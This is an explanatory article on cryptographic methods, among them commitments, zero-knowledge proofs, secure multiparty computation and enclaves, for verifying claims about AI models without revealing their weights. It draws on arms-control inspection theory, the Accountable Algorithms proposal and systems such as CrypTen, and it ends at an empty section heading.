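# Cryptographic and privacy-preserving verification of AI systems in research before 2023

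## The problem of checking an AI system without seeing inside it

Verifying an AI system means checking a claim about how someone built or ran it. Before 2023, researchers in cryptography, machine learning and computer hardware proposed ways for an outsider to do this without receiving the system, and scholars of AI governance asked whether regulators or treaty inspectors could use them. In this literature, the prover makes the claim and the verifier checks it.

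Suppose an inspector must confirm that a laboratory ran the model it declared, which a regulator had tested and approved for deciding loan applications. The inspector can see the applications and the decisions but not which model produced them, so the laboratory could have substituted a cheaper or harsher one. The direct check would be to take a copy of the approved model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour, and repeat the inference, which means running the model on the same applications, to compare the outputs. But anyone who holds the weights can use the model, sell it or have it stolen. The laboratory therefore refuses to share them, leaving the inspector with only its unverified claim that it ran the approved model.

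### Why openness and secrecy conflict

Arms inspectors faced this problem long before AI laboratories did. Rival states would often both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is what else inspectors would learn while checking compliance. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. However, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also find out how best to attack it.

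Their model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm. If τ falls below some minimum, τ_min, cheating pays and the monitoring state has no reason to trust the deal; this is the transparency requirement. If τ rises above some maximum, τ_max, the inspections expose so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping its promise; this is the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only when

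τ_min ≤ τ_max.

The minimum level of monitoring rises when a state could arm quickly and to great effect, and the maximum falls when valuable secrets lie close to what inspectors must see. If inspection reveals nothing of military use, there is no maximum. Coe and Vaynman derive that some deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring is imperfect.

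Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam also lived in those palaces and the same office protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Britain had a more ordinary secret between the world wars. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which was partly why the Admiralty opposed inspections.

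Better design can sometimes resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the next round of talks it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The treaty followed in 1987, partly because of the sensor and partly because Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military's objections served mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

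Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, and the comparison is imperfect. In their cases, the secrets lay near what was being inspected. A model's weights are both what the inspector wants to examine and the secret itself, so inspecting them directly would reveal nearly everything the laboratory hoped to protect. However, a model's output is the result of a calculation, and cryptographers can prove statements about calculations using methods that do not work for missiles.

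Coe and Vaynman also consider a neutral third party that would inspect everything and report only whether the state was complying. This would remove the conflict in principle, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Much of the cryptography described below is meant to do the work of such an intermediary without needing one.

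### Four claims an inspector might check

In the loan example, the claim is that a particular output came from a particular model. The claim covers a single run or a batch of runs, and the inspector needs a way to tie each decision to the weights the regulator approved.

A laboratory might instead claim that its model has a certain property, such as answering four-fifths of a set of test questions correctly. The laboratory has to commit to a model before it sees the questions, or it could train one to answer them. Even a valid result doesn't show which model the laboratory's customers get, so a regulator who cares how the model performs in use must also check which model produced the outputs customers receive.

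A claim that the laboratory trained the model in a certain way, for example on some data and not on others, is harder to check because the finished weights contain no readable record of their training. The evidence has to come from the training run. An international agreement might also require verifying that no other model was trained, including on computers the inspector may not know about.

### The tools

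**Hash commitment.** A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, compares it to a fingerprint. Anyone with the data can check that they produce a given hash, but in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash or find two pieces of data with the same hash. A scientist who wants credit for a result before publishing it can print its hash in a newspaper. When the result comes out, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the scientist had the result by that date. A laboratory can commit to its model's weights in the same way, by publishing their hash. The weights stay secret, and the laboratory cannot later swap them unnoticed. If outsiders could guess the data, they could hash each guess and compare, so cryptographers mix in a secret random number.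 A commitment does not show how good the model is.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel illustrates it with a prover who wants to show that two cups hold the same number of balls without revealing that number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces how many it will hold after she pours in either cup. The verifier picks a cup, she pours it in, and they count the balls. If the cups differ, her announcement can be right for only one of them, so she fails half the time. After twenty rounds, each with a new secret number in the bucket, a cheating prover's chance of passing every round is below one in a million. The verifier cannot work out how many balls were in the cup because he never learns how many were already in the bucket.

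Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. In the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with only a modest amount exchange messages and toss coins. The verifier must almost always accept a true statement, and no prover may have more than a tiny probability of getting a false one accepted. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could have produced by herself everything she sees in the exchange, or something she could not tell apart from it.

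**zk-SNARK.** A zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that the prover publishes once and anyone can check quickly. A proof by question and answer convinces only the person who asks the questions, because the two parties could have rehearsed the exchange. Users of the cryptocurrency Zcash can use zk-SNARKs to show that they have enough money for a payment without revealing their balance.

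Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, write the case of an AI model as

y = f(x; w),

where x is a public input such as an image, w the hidden weights, f the calculation that the model performs and y its output. The proof shows that the prover knows some w that gives y. By itself this is too weak for the inspector, because weights that the regulator never saw might give y too. Kang and colleagues therefore calculate the hash of w inside the proof and make it public. If it matches the hash that the regulator recorded when it tested the model, the decision came from the approved weights. One weakness lies outside the mathematics. The zk-SNARKs that Garfinkel describes need an initial setup, and whoever keeps the secret by-products of that setup can forge proofs.

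In **secure multiparty computation (MPC)**, several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. For example, three colleagues can find their total pay without revealing their salaries to each other. Each splits her salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds the three numbers she holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total pay. More elaborate protocols can calculate any function of the secret inputs. In 2008, Danish sugar-beet growers used MPC for an auction with over a thousand bidders, which Garfinkel counts as its first economically significant use. In an inspection, the laboratory could enter its model's weights and the inspector could enter secret test questions, and both would learn only the score.

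Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, which ordinary encryption does not allow. In a scheme that allows addition, for instance, the computer combines the encrypted forms of two numbers, and whoever holds the key decrypts the result to get their sum. Fully homomorphic schemes, the first of which Craig Gentry invented in 2009, allow any calculation. A customer could send her encrypted DNA to a health service and get back an encrypted list of risks that only she can read.

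A **secure enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026), enclaves keep data confidential and computation intact even when an attacker controls the surrounding system. Many phones store the owner's fingerprint data in an enclave, where apps can't reach it. The protection comes from the chip's design, so a design flaw can undo it.

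A remote party cannot tell from an answer alone whether it came from an enclave. In remote attestation, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected. A banking app that refuses to run on a phone with a modified operating system may rely on this kind of check. Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether the program is any good.

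| Tool | What it hides | What it shows | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The data, if nobody can guess them | That the data are the same as on the day of publication | The hash function and the record of the date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the truth of the statement | That the statement is true, with a tiny chance of error | The verifier's own random choices; often an unproven mathematical assumption |
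| zk-SNARK | The private inputs, such as weights | That the prover knows private inputs that give the stated output | Mathematical assumptions; in many schemes, the people who ran the setup |
| MPC | Each party's input | The joint result, which is reliable only if the protocol can withstand cheats | That the parties do not collude beyond the protocol's limit |
| Homomorphic encryption | The customer's data | Nothing about whether the calculation was right | The party that does the calculation |
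| Secure enclave | Program data, from the machine's owner | Nothing to a distant party, without attestation | The chip's designer and maker |
| Remote attestation | Nothing by itself | Which software the chip loaded | The maker, who vouches for the signing key |

### Hiding a calculation and checking it

Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps data from people who should not see it, from integrity, which protects data from improper changes. An AI inspector needs integrity in a wider sense, meaning that the output is the true result of running the agreed program on the agreed inputs.

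Homomorphic encryption protects the inputs to a model but cannot show that the model ran correctly. Suppose a health service, to save money, sends every customer an encrypted "no elevated risk" without analysing anyone's DNA. The customers' data stays private, but the answer is worthless, and the decrypted message looks the same as it would have if the service had done the work. For this reason, Kang and colleagues set homomorphic encryption aside as a means of verification. If a laboratory published its model's weights, anyone could repeat its calculations, but the weights would no longer be secret. A zk-SNARK with a commitment provides both privacy and verification on mathematical grounds, while an enclave with attestation provides both as long as its hardware remains secure.

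Even a perfect tool of this kind protects only the calculation, so the result can still reveal private information. If only two colleagues use MPC to add up their salaries, each can subtract her own from the total to find the other's. Similarly, an attacker who sends a model enough questions can use the answers to build a close imitation of it, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes. If a laboratory proves each answer in zero knowledge, the answers may still reveal a good deal about its model, even though the proofs reveal nothing.

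### Who might cheat, and how

Cryptographers state what a protocol can withstand by describing an adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may also break the protocol by sending false messages or running a different calculation. The semi-honest model suits hospitals that want to pool patient records for research, since they all want the right answer and mainly worry about leaks.

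An inspector may also be malicious, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how much this matters with an example from number theory. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo x if y and some square z² leave the same remainder when divided by x. For suitable large x, nobody knows a fast way to tell residues from non-residues. A prover who can tell them apart wants to convince a verifier that y is a non-residue. The verifier picks a random z, secretly tosses a coin, and sends either z² or z²y modulo x, depending on the result. If y is a non-residue, only z² gives a residue, so the prover can name the coin toss every time. If y is a residue, both choices look alike, so the prover can only guess and has a 1/2ⁿ chance of being right n times in a row.

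A verifier who follows the protocol learns nothing from this except that y is a non-residue, because she already knows the result of her coin flip. But she could skip the coin flip and send the number 42. She would then learn from the prover's reply whether 42 is a residue, which she may have been unable to work out herself. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require zero knowledge to hold even when the verifier departs from the protocol, and construct a different proof that meets this standard.

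When an inspector checks a laboratory's AI system, the threat model must allow for the laboratory cheating. A protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties lets the laboratory and the inspector compute something together while keeping their secrets from each other. But the inspector must still assume that the laboratory entered the weights it declared and followed the instructions, which is what the inspection is supposed to check.

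## Accountable Algorithms: proving that an automated decision followed a fixed rule

When a government agency refuses a person a visa or picks her for a tax audit, it can tell her which rule it used, but she cannot tell whether its computer applied that rule to her case. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed that agencies use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that the rule was applied. The cryptography came from the 2015 doctoral dissertation of Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at Princeton.

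### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues want the agency to show procedural regularity, which means that it decided every case under an announced set of rules, consistently applied. They break this into four conditions:

- The agency uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
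- If the rule needs random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result controls them.

The idea comes from American constitutional law. Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has held that due process requires general rules rather than rules made for one person.

### Why publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Legal scholars had argued for twenty years that automated decisions needed more transparency. Publishing a program's source code provides only limited transparency, because even experts often misread code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in public code. The code of a machine learning system reveals even less, because it describes how the system learns and not the rule it has learned.

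Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the agency ran it. A lottery program that draws fresh random numbers on each run will produce different winners, so nobody can check a result by rerunning it. A corrupt official could rerun the program until it picked his cousin, and the list he announced would still be a possible outcome of an honest draw.

Testing the system from outside is also limited, because the tester learns only about the inputs she tries, and a slightly different input may get a different decision. The mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an agency should design its system from the start so that it can prove the properties that matter.

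Publishing the rule and the data can also do harm. Tax cheats would learn which entries trigger an audit, lenders would lose trade secrets, and applicants' financial or medical data might become public. An agency or lender could avoid these harms by proving that it followed its rule while keeping the rule and the data secret.

### The protocol, worked on a visa lottery

The United States holds an annual lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas, open to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department sorts the applicants into six regions, puts each region's applicants in random order and takes the winners from the top of each list. Winners who pass a further screening get visas. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Some applicants suspect that the department favours friends of the United States.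 Winners may also face reprisals at home because people suppose they are collaborators.

Publishing the program would not remove this suspicion, because the program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat the draw. The department also cannot publish the list of applicants, since many of them do not want anyone to know they applied. Kroll and colleagues therefore redesign the lottery.

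Well before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its rule, a program f, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it committed after the applications arrived, it could tailor the program to them. A related proposal, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to prevent officials from back-dating such records.

**The randomness.** The program calculates all its random numbers from a seed, a short random value. The same seed always gives the same numbers, which makes the draw repeatable, but whoever chooses the seed also chooses the winners. The department can avoid this by mixing values from several sources. It commits in advance to a secret number r, and officials later draw another number p at a public ceremony, for example with numbered balls. The program combines both with an identifier u for each applicant, calculated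 from her application:

s = H(r, p, u),

where H is a hash function and s determines her place in the order.

In a toy version, H adds r, p and an applicant's identifier and keeps the last digit, and the lowest result wins. If r is 7, p is 5 and three applicants have the identifiers 3, 8 and 1, the sums are 15, 20 and 13. The results are 5, 0 and 3, so the second applicant wins. The department could not have chosen 7 to help her, because it committed to 7 before the ceremony produced the 5.

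The department must publish a commitment to each application before the ceremony. Otherwise, it could alter an application until the identifier gave the result it wanted. Each commitment has an opening key, a secret value that lets its holder show what the commitment contains. If the department gives an applicant the key to her own commitment, she can check that the department entered the application she sent.

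**The announcement and the proof.** The department announces the winning entries, W, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a program f, a number r and applications x₁, …, xₙ that match the earlier commitments and satisfy

f(x₁, …, xₙ; r, p) = W.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the program or any application. When the decision is private, as with a tax audit, the agency also commits to the decision and proves that the three commitments are consistent.

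With commitments alone, the department could commit to gibberish or lose the opening key, and nobody would notice until a court asked to see the program. The proof prevents this from the start, since the department cannot prove what a program does without having it. A court can still order the department to open its commitments later, and auditors still have to check that the program does what the visa statute requires.

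But the proof assumes the list of applicants is genuine. The department could add invented applicants and give any visas they won to people of its choosing. Kroll and colleagues point to methods from electronic voting that guard against extra entries, but call the problem technically nontrivial. They also omit a full technical analysis of the lottery and warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

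### Whether the rule is fair

Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. For example, a lender could commit to a rule that refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, apply it without exception and publish a valid proof for every refusal.

Committing to an audit rule early makes it harder for a corrupt tax office to aim the rule at one person, because the office has to guess further ahead what that person's return will contain. But giving extra weight to one combination of postcode, gender and month of birth may be enough to single someone out, and an official can know those details years in advance.

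Their fuller reply is that the agency can also prove chosen properties of the rule. A regulator publishes a second program, T, that examines decision rules, and the agency proves in zero knowledge that its committed rule would pass. T might check that the rule never uses an applicant's religion. Or a lender could run its rule twice on each applicant, once with her recorded gender g and once with the other gender g′, and prove that

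f(x, g) = f(x, g′)

for every applicant, where x stands for the rest of her data. The lender reveals neither its formula nor anyone's finances.

A rule can pass this test and still discriminate. Postcodes can stand in for race, for example, so a lender that ignores race may still refuse mostly black applicants. Ignoring a sensitive attribute can even cause unfairness. A social network that treats rare names as a sign of a fake profile will wrongly flag many Native American users, because unique names are common among them. It could correct the error only by taking their background into account.

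Another possible test is statistical parity, which requires that each group receive a favourable decision at the same rate:

P(yes | group A) = P(yes | group B).

A company could meet this standard for job interviews by inviting unqualified minority candidates whom it never meant to hire. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues instead proposed in 2012 that similar people should have similar chances. In the case of a yes-or-no decision, this means that for any two people x and x′,

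|P(yes | x) − P(yes | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′),

where d measures how much the two differ in ways relevant to the decision. Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and that is often what the parties to a discrimination case disagree about.

The reply therefore works only for properties that someone can define precisely enough to program. Within that limit it is useful, because a lender that claims to ignore gender would have to prove it. Kroll and colleagues want lawmakers and agencies to specify properties that software must provably have, and courts to review the decisions afterwards, so that programmers do not settle what fairness means.

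Kroll had given a reason for this in his dissertation abstract, which Gotsis (2015), *Joshua Kroll's PreFPO will take place Feb 3, 2015 at 2pm*, circulated to Princeton's computer scientists. Kroll writes that computer scientists usually ask for an exact specification and then verify that a system meets it, but laws are often ambiguous because agreeing on an exact meaning would have been politically impossible. People therefore argue afterwards about what a law permits. He adds that even a rule built into cryptography matters only if people follow it, because of their own incentives or for fear of punishment. A court can learn from a failed proof that something is wrong, but it still has to act.

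### Testing learned models for fairness

Machine learning makes the rule harder to state, but a decision-maker can commit to it just as easily, because a finished model is a file of weights. Testing the model for statistical parity requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. American lending regulations generally forbid lenders to ask about race, so a lender may lack the data to show that it treats races equally.

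In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus and colleagues used secure multiparty computation. Each user splits her sensitive attribute, such as race, into secret shares for a company and a regulator. Together they can train a model under a fairness constraint, check whether a finished model meets the constraint, or verify that a disputed decision came from the model the regulator checked.

Kilbertus and colleagues ran their experiments with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The datasets included census records, German credit applications, police stops in New York and COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores. They could train and check models on these data without exposing the sensitive attributes, although training took far longer than checking. The protocols assume that the company and the regulator are semi-honest, meaning that they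 follow the protocol even if they try to learn extra information from it, but a company with something to hide may deviate from the protocol.

Segal and colleagues, in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2021), designed a test for any trained model, including a deep neural network. A tester runs the hidden model on a set of examples and measures how its outputs differ between groups, while cryptography protects both the model and the examples. The method can then link later decisions to the model that passed. The paper separately considers the case where the developer knows the test examples in advance.

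Such a certificate is statistical. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, a tester needs about 740 randomly chosen people from a group to measure its approval rate to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. When the tester compares two groups, the errors can add up to ten points. The result holds only for the population the tester sampled, so a bank that moves into a new city would need a new test.

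### Proofs about hidden networks in 2025 and 2026

Later systems prove properties from a model's weights, so they do not rely on a sample of people. FairZK, which Tianyu Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a network's weights and summary figures about the inputs to calculate a limit on how unfair the network can be. It then proves in zero knowledge that the calculation is correct. The developers reported producing a proof for a network with 47 million weights in under six minutes.

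Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, turned to robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output much. They give the example of a hospital whose model predicts patients' risk from their reported symptoms. A typing error should not move a patient into another risk class, but the hospital cannot publish the weights to show this, because they may reveal private health data. For a given input x₀, the hospital must prove that

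class(x) = class(x₀) for every x within ε of x₀,

where ε is the largest change allowed in any one input number.

The range contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot prove the claim. Their system, PANDA, uses an existing method, CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines. It then carries these bounds through the layers to find the highest score a rival class could get relative to the predicted one.

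Suppose, for example, that the rival's score minus the predicted class's score is

D(x) = max(x, 0) − x/2 − 1,

and that x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Over that range the straight line x/2 + 1/2 never falls below max(x, 0). Replacing the bent function with the line gives

D(x) ≤ (x/2 + 1/2) − x/2 − 1 = −1/2.

The rival therefore scores at least half a point less for every permitted x, and the prediction cannot change.

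Finding good lines for a large network takes a long search, and calculations inside a zero-knowledge proof are slow. PANDA's prover therefore searches outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines enclose the function. Four inequalities are enough to prove this. The system also ties the result to a commitment to the hospital's weights.

Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA takes five minutes to prove local robustness for a network of more than 2.9 million weights and ten seconds to verify the proof. Earlier zero-knowledge systems for robustness relied on exponential-time algorithms and could only handle networks about ten thousand times smaller. An earlier fairness system that Zhong and colleagues cite handled only about 100 weights.

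Even so, language models with billions of weights are roughly a thousand times larger than PANDA's example. Because the straight lines are approximate, the method may also fail to certify a network that is robust. Each proof covers only one input and those close to it, so the hospital would need another proof for a patient with different symptoms.

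## Secure multiparty computation for machine learning, from SecureML to CrypTen

A laboratory that proves in zero knowledge how well its model answers a set of test questions has to see the questions, because the prover carries out the whole calculation. The inspector then cannot safely reuse them. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) keeps both the questions and the weights secret. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers extended private inference from small networks that read handwritten digits to networks that classify photographs. Most of them wanted to protect customers' data from the companies that run models, and they usually assumed that all parties would follow the protocol.

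### Adding and multiplying secret numbers

Many MPC systems for machine learning use additive secret sharing, the method the three colleagues used to add up their salaries. The laboratory splits each weight into two random-looking shares and gives one to each of two servers. The inspector turns each test question into numbers and splits them the same way. The servers calculate with the shares and send their shares of the result to the inspector, who adds them to get the result. The laboratory and the inspector can run one server each, because each then holds only one share of each of the other's secret numbers.

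The servers work modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Suppose the number is 101, the input is 5 and the weight is 7. The inspector picks a random number, say 62, for the first server and gives the second server 44, because 62 + 44 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 5. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so it reveals nothing about the 5. The laboratory splits the 7 into 20 and 88 in the same way.

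To add the two secrets, 5 and 7, each server adds its own two shares modulo 101. The first server gets 82, and the second gets 132, which reduces to 31. These two results add up to 113, which reduces to 12, the sum of the secrets. The servers don't have to communicate to do the addition, so it adds very little overhead.

Multiplication is harder, because (62 + 44) × (20 + 88) contains products such as 62 × 88, whose factors are on different servers. The usual solution is a triple prepared in advance, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all split between the servers. If x is the input and y the weight, the servers calculate and reveal

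ε = x − a and δ = y − b.

Since x = a + ε and y = b + δ, the product is

xy = c + εb + δa + εδ.

Both servers now know ε and δ, so they can calculate shares of xy using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. With the triple (3, 4, 12), they reveal 5 − 3 = 2 and 7 − 4 = 3, and the result is

12 + 2·4 + 3·3 + 2·3 = 35.

Neither server sees the input, the weight, the triple or the product. The shares might look like this:

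| Number | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 62 | 44 | 5 |
| Weight y | 20 | 88 | 7 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| b | 90 | 15 | 4 |
| c | 33 | 80 | 12 |
| x − a (revealed) | 12 | 91 | 2 |
| y − b (revealed) | 31 | 73 | 3 |
| Product xy | 66 | 70 | 35 |

To get the last row, each server adds its share of c, twice its share of b, and three times its share of a. The first server also adds 2·3.

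The servers learn nothing about x from the revealed 2, because a was equally likely to be any number. But they can use each triple only once. If they masked two inputs with the same a, the difference between the revealed numbers would equal the difference between the inputs.

Each multiplication therefore requires the servers to exchange messages, and a network with millions of weights needs millions of multiplications. In *CrypTen*, Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) have a trusted third party make the triples because this is faster, though they planned to add methods that need no such party. This is a weak point for an inspection, because a third party who knew a and saw the revealed ε could add them to recover x.

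### Why ReLU is expensive

Weights are usually decimals, but secret sharing needs whole numbers. CrypTen multiplies each decimal by a fixed power of two and rounds the result. If the multiplier is 16, then 0.75 becomes 12 and 0.5 becomes 8. Their product, 96, includes the multiplier twice, so the servers divide it by 16 to get 6, which represents 0.375.

Graphics processors, which run most neural networks, have fast multiplication software for floating-point numbers but not for the 64-bit integers that CrypTen uses. CrypTen therefore splits each integer into four 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces. It needs ten of the sixteen possible products, because the other six affect only bits beyond the 64 that it keeps. As a result, one private multiplication takes several times the work of an ordinary one, even before the servers exchange any data.

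ReLU, a function that many networks apply after each layer, takes far more work to compute. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An ordinary computer does this almost instantly, but a server cannot tell from its share whether the secret is positive. Suppose that the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, and the first server holds 62. The secret is 5 if the second server holds 44, but 96, which stands for −5, if it holds 34.

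To find the sign without revealing it, CrypTen's servers convert their shares into shares of individual binary digits. They then add these up with carries, as in long addition. The carries require private multiplications, and later carries depend on earlier ones, so the servers have to exchange messages over several rounds. They end up with shares of a bit that is 1 if the number z is positive and 0 otherwise, and multiply it by z:

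ReLU(z) = z · [z > 0].

Softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, requires exponentials and division. CrypTen approximates both by repeated additions and multiplications.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues published CryptoNets in 2016. It used homomorphic encryption, which let a single server run a neural network on an encrypted image sent by the customer. The encryption allowed only additions and multiplications, so the researchers replaced the usual nonlinear functions with squaring. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, CryptoNets was 99 per cent accurate and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. It reached that rate by processing thousands of images together, so a customer with one image had to wait minutes.

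Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang's SecureML (2017) split the data between two servers that must not collude, and could both train and run models. It trained regression models on datasets with up to millions of entries, and was the first system to train a neural network privately. Its network for MNIST was small, and classifying one digit took about five seconds. Nearly all of that time was preparation that the servers could do before the image arrived.

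Delphi, by Pratyush Mishra and colleagues (2020), also moved the heaviest cryptography into a preparation phase. It replaced some of a network's ReLUs with quadratic functions, which are faster to compute under MPC, and searched automatically for replacements that reduced accuracy only slightly. After preparation, it produced predictions up to 22 times faster than the best earlier system in tests on small colour images.

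In the same year, Nishant Kumar and colleagues released CrypTFlow, which converts ordinary machine learning programs into MPC protocols. Three servers using it could run ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with about 25 million weights, on an ImageNet photograph in about 30 seconds. The network was as accurate as without encryption.

Facebook's AI research group built CrypTen for programmers with no training in cryptography. It imitates PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, and works with any number of parties. Knott and colleagues prove that it leaks nothing even if all parties but one pool what they see, provided that everyone follows the protocol. Two parties could classify an image in two to three seconds and identify the sounds in a speech recording in less time than the recording lasted. However, all parties in these benchmarks ran on one machine, so their messages never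 crossed a network. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that CrypTen would be slower across separate machines. An inspector and a laboratory would probably use separate machines, in different buildings or even different countries.

### The price of security against cheats

Kang and colleagues dismiss MPC for verification because protection against malicious parties costs too much. They write that it can take up to 550 GB of communication and 657 seconds of computing for one example. Their source is Pentyala, Dowsley and De Cock (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, which describes a system that recognises emotions in videos of actors. The videos last three to five seconds, and a network with 1.48 million weights examines seven to ten small greyscale frames from each. The February 2021 version gives these averages for one video:

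| Servers | Assumed behaviour of corrupt servers | Time | Traffic per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Semi-honest | 512 s | 669 GB |
| Two | Malicious | 8,424 s | 7,783 GB |
| Three, at most one corrupt | Semi-honest | 13 s | 2.5 GB |
| Three, at most one corrupt | Malicious | 48 s | 11 GB |
| Four, at most one corrupt | Malicious | 18 s | 4.6 GB |

Kang and colleagues' figures do not appear among these results. Dividing the results by the number of frames does not produce them either; it gives about 780 to 1,110 GB and 840 to 1,200 seconds per frame for two malicious parties. The figures may come from the conference version of the paper, published later in 2021.

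The February results support Kang and colleagues' conclusion for two parties but not for three. With two parties, each video required 7,783 GB of traffic, which would take about a week to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. With three servers, malicious security added only 35 seconds.

Three servers are faster because they can multiply without a triple. The owner of a secret x splits it into x₁, x₂ and x₃ and gives each server two of the three shares. The product

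(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

has nine terms, and for each term some server holds both factors. Each server adds up three terms, masks the sum with a random number and sends one number to one other server.

Secret tags protect against malicious servers. Suppose the servers hold shares of a key, 20, that none of them knows, and the tag of a number is that number times the key, modulo 101. The tag of 35 is then 94. If a server alters its share to change the result to 36, the matching tag is 13, so the server must add 20 to its share of the tag to avoid detection. Without the key, it has to guess, with about a one in a hundred chance of being right. Real systems use much larger numbers, which makes the chance negligible. The servers must also update the tags at every multiplication, which adds to the traffic.

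The more efficient protocols require a third server that will not collude with the laboratory or the inspector. This is easier to arrange than Coe and Vaynman's neutral inspector, because the third server never sees the secrets. But if either side secretly controlled the server, it could combine the shares and read the other's data. CrypTFlow takes another approach, using hardware with integrity guarantees to check that each party follows the protocol, which means the parties have to trust the chip's maker. CrypTFlow reports running ImageNet models in under two minutes with this protection.

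### What a private test would tell an inspector

With such a protocol, an inspector could give one secret test to several laboratories in turn. The inspector and the laboratory would both have to stay online during the test. The laboratory would also normally have to reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, because the architecture determines which calculation the servers perform.

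Even a maliciously secure protocol guarantees only that the servers compute correctly on the inputs they receive, so it would not catch a laboratory that entered different weights from those it uses to serve customers. Pentyala and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in video classification. A person who knew which frames the classifier would examine could insert misleading ones there. Their protocol therefore hides the choice of frames, but it does not show that the video is genuine.

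The servers can detect substituted weights by checking them against a commitment that the laboratory published before the test. They compute the hash of the secret-shared weights under MPC and reveal only whether it matches. The protocol must be secure against malicious parties, or the laboratory's server could falsify the comparison.

The check adds work because the servers have to hash every weight. Ordinary hash functions scramble individual bits, and bit operations are what make ReLU slow to compute on secret shares. Kang and colleagues' proofs use Poseidon, a hash function that consists mainly of additions and multiplications, and such functions also suit secret sharing better. The servers would have to check the weights only once per test, however many questions followed, since the tags would expose any later change to the shares.

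A match shows that the score came from the committed model, but showing that the answers customers receive also come from that model would require something like a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. The laboratory has reason to distrust the inspector too, who could enter wrong answers to make it fail. If the inspector also commits to the questions and answers in advance, a court can examine them in a dispute.

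Another difficulty arises when engineers alter a model to make it run faster under MPC. Pentyala and colleagues replaced softmax with a simpler function in a trained emotion-recognition model, and accuracy changed only from 56 to 56.8 per cent. But an inspector looking for rare, dangerous behaviour would need to know that such a change had not hidden or removed it. The weights stay the same, so a hash of them would not reveal the change. The commitment therefore has to cover the program as well.

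### Private language models in 2025 and 2026

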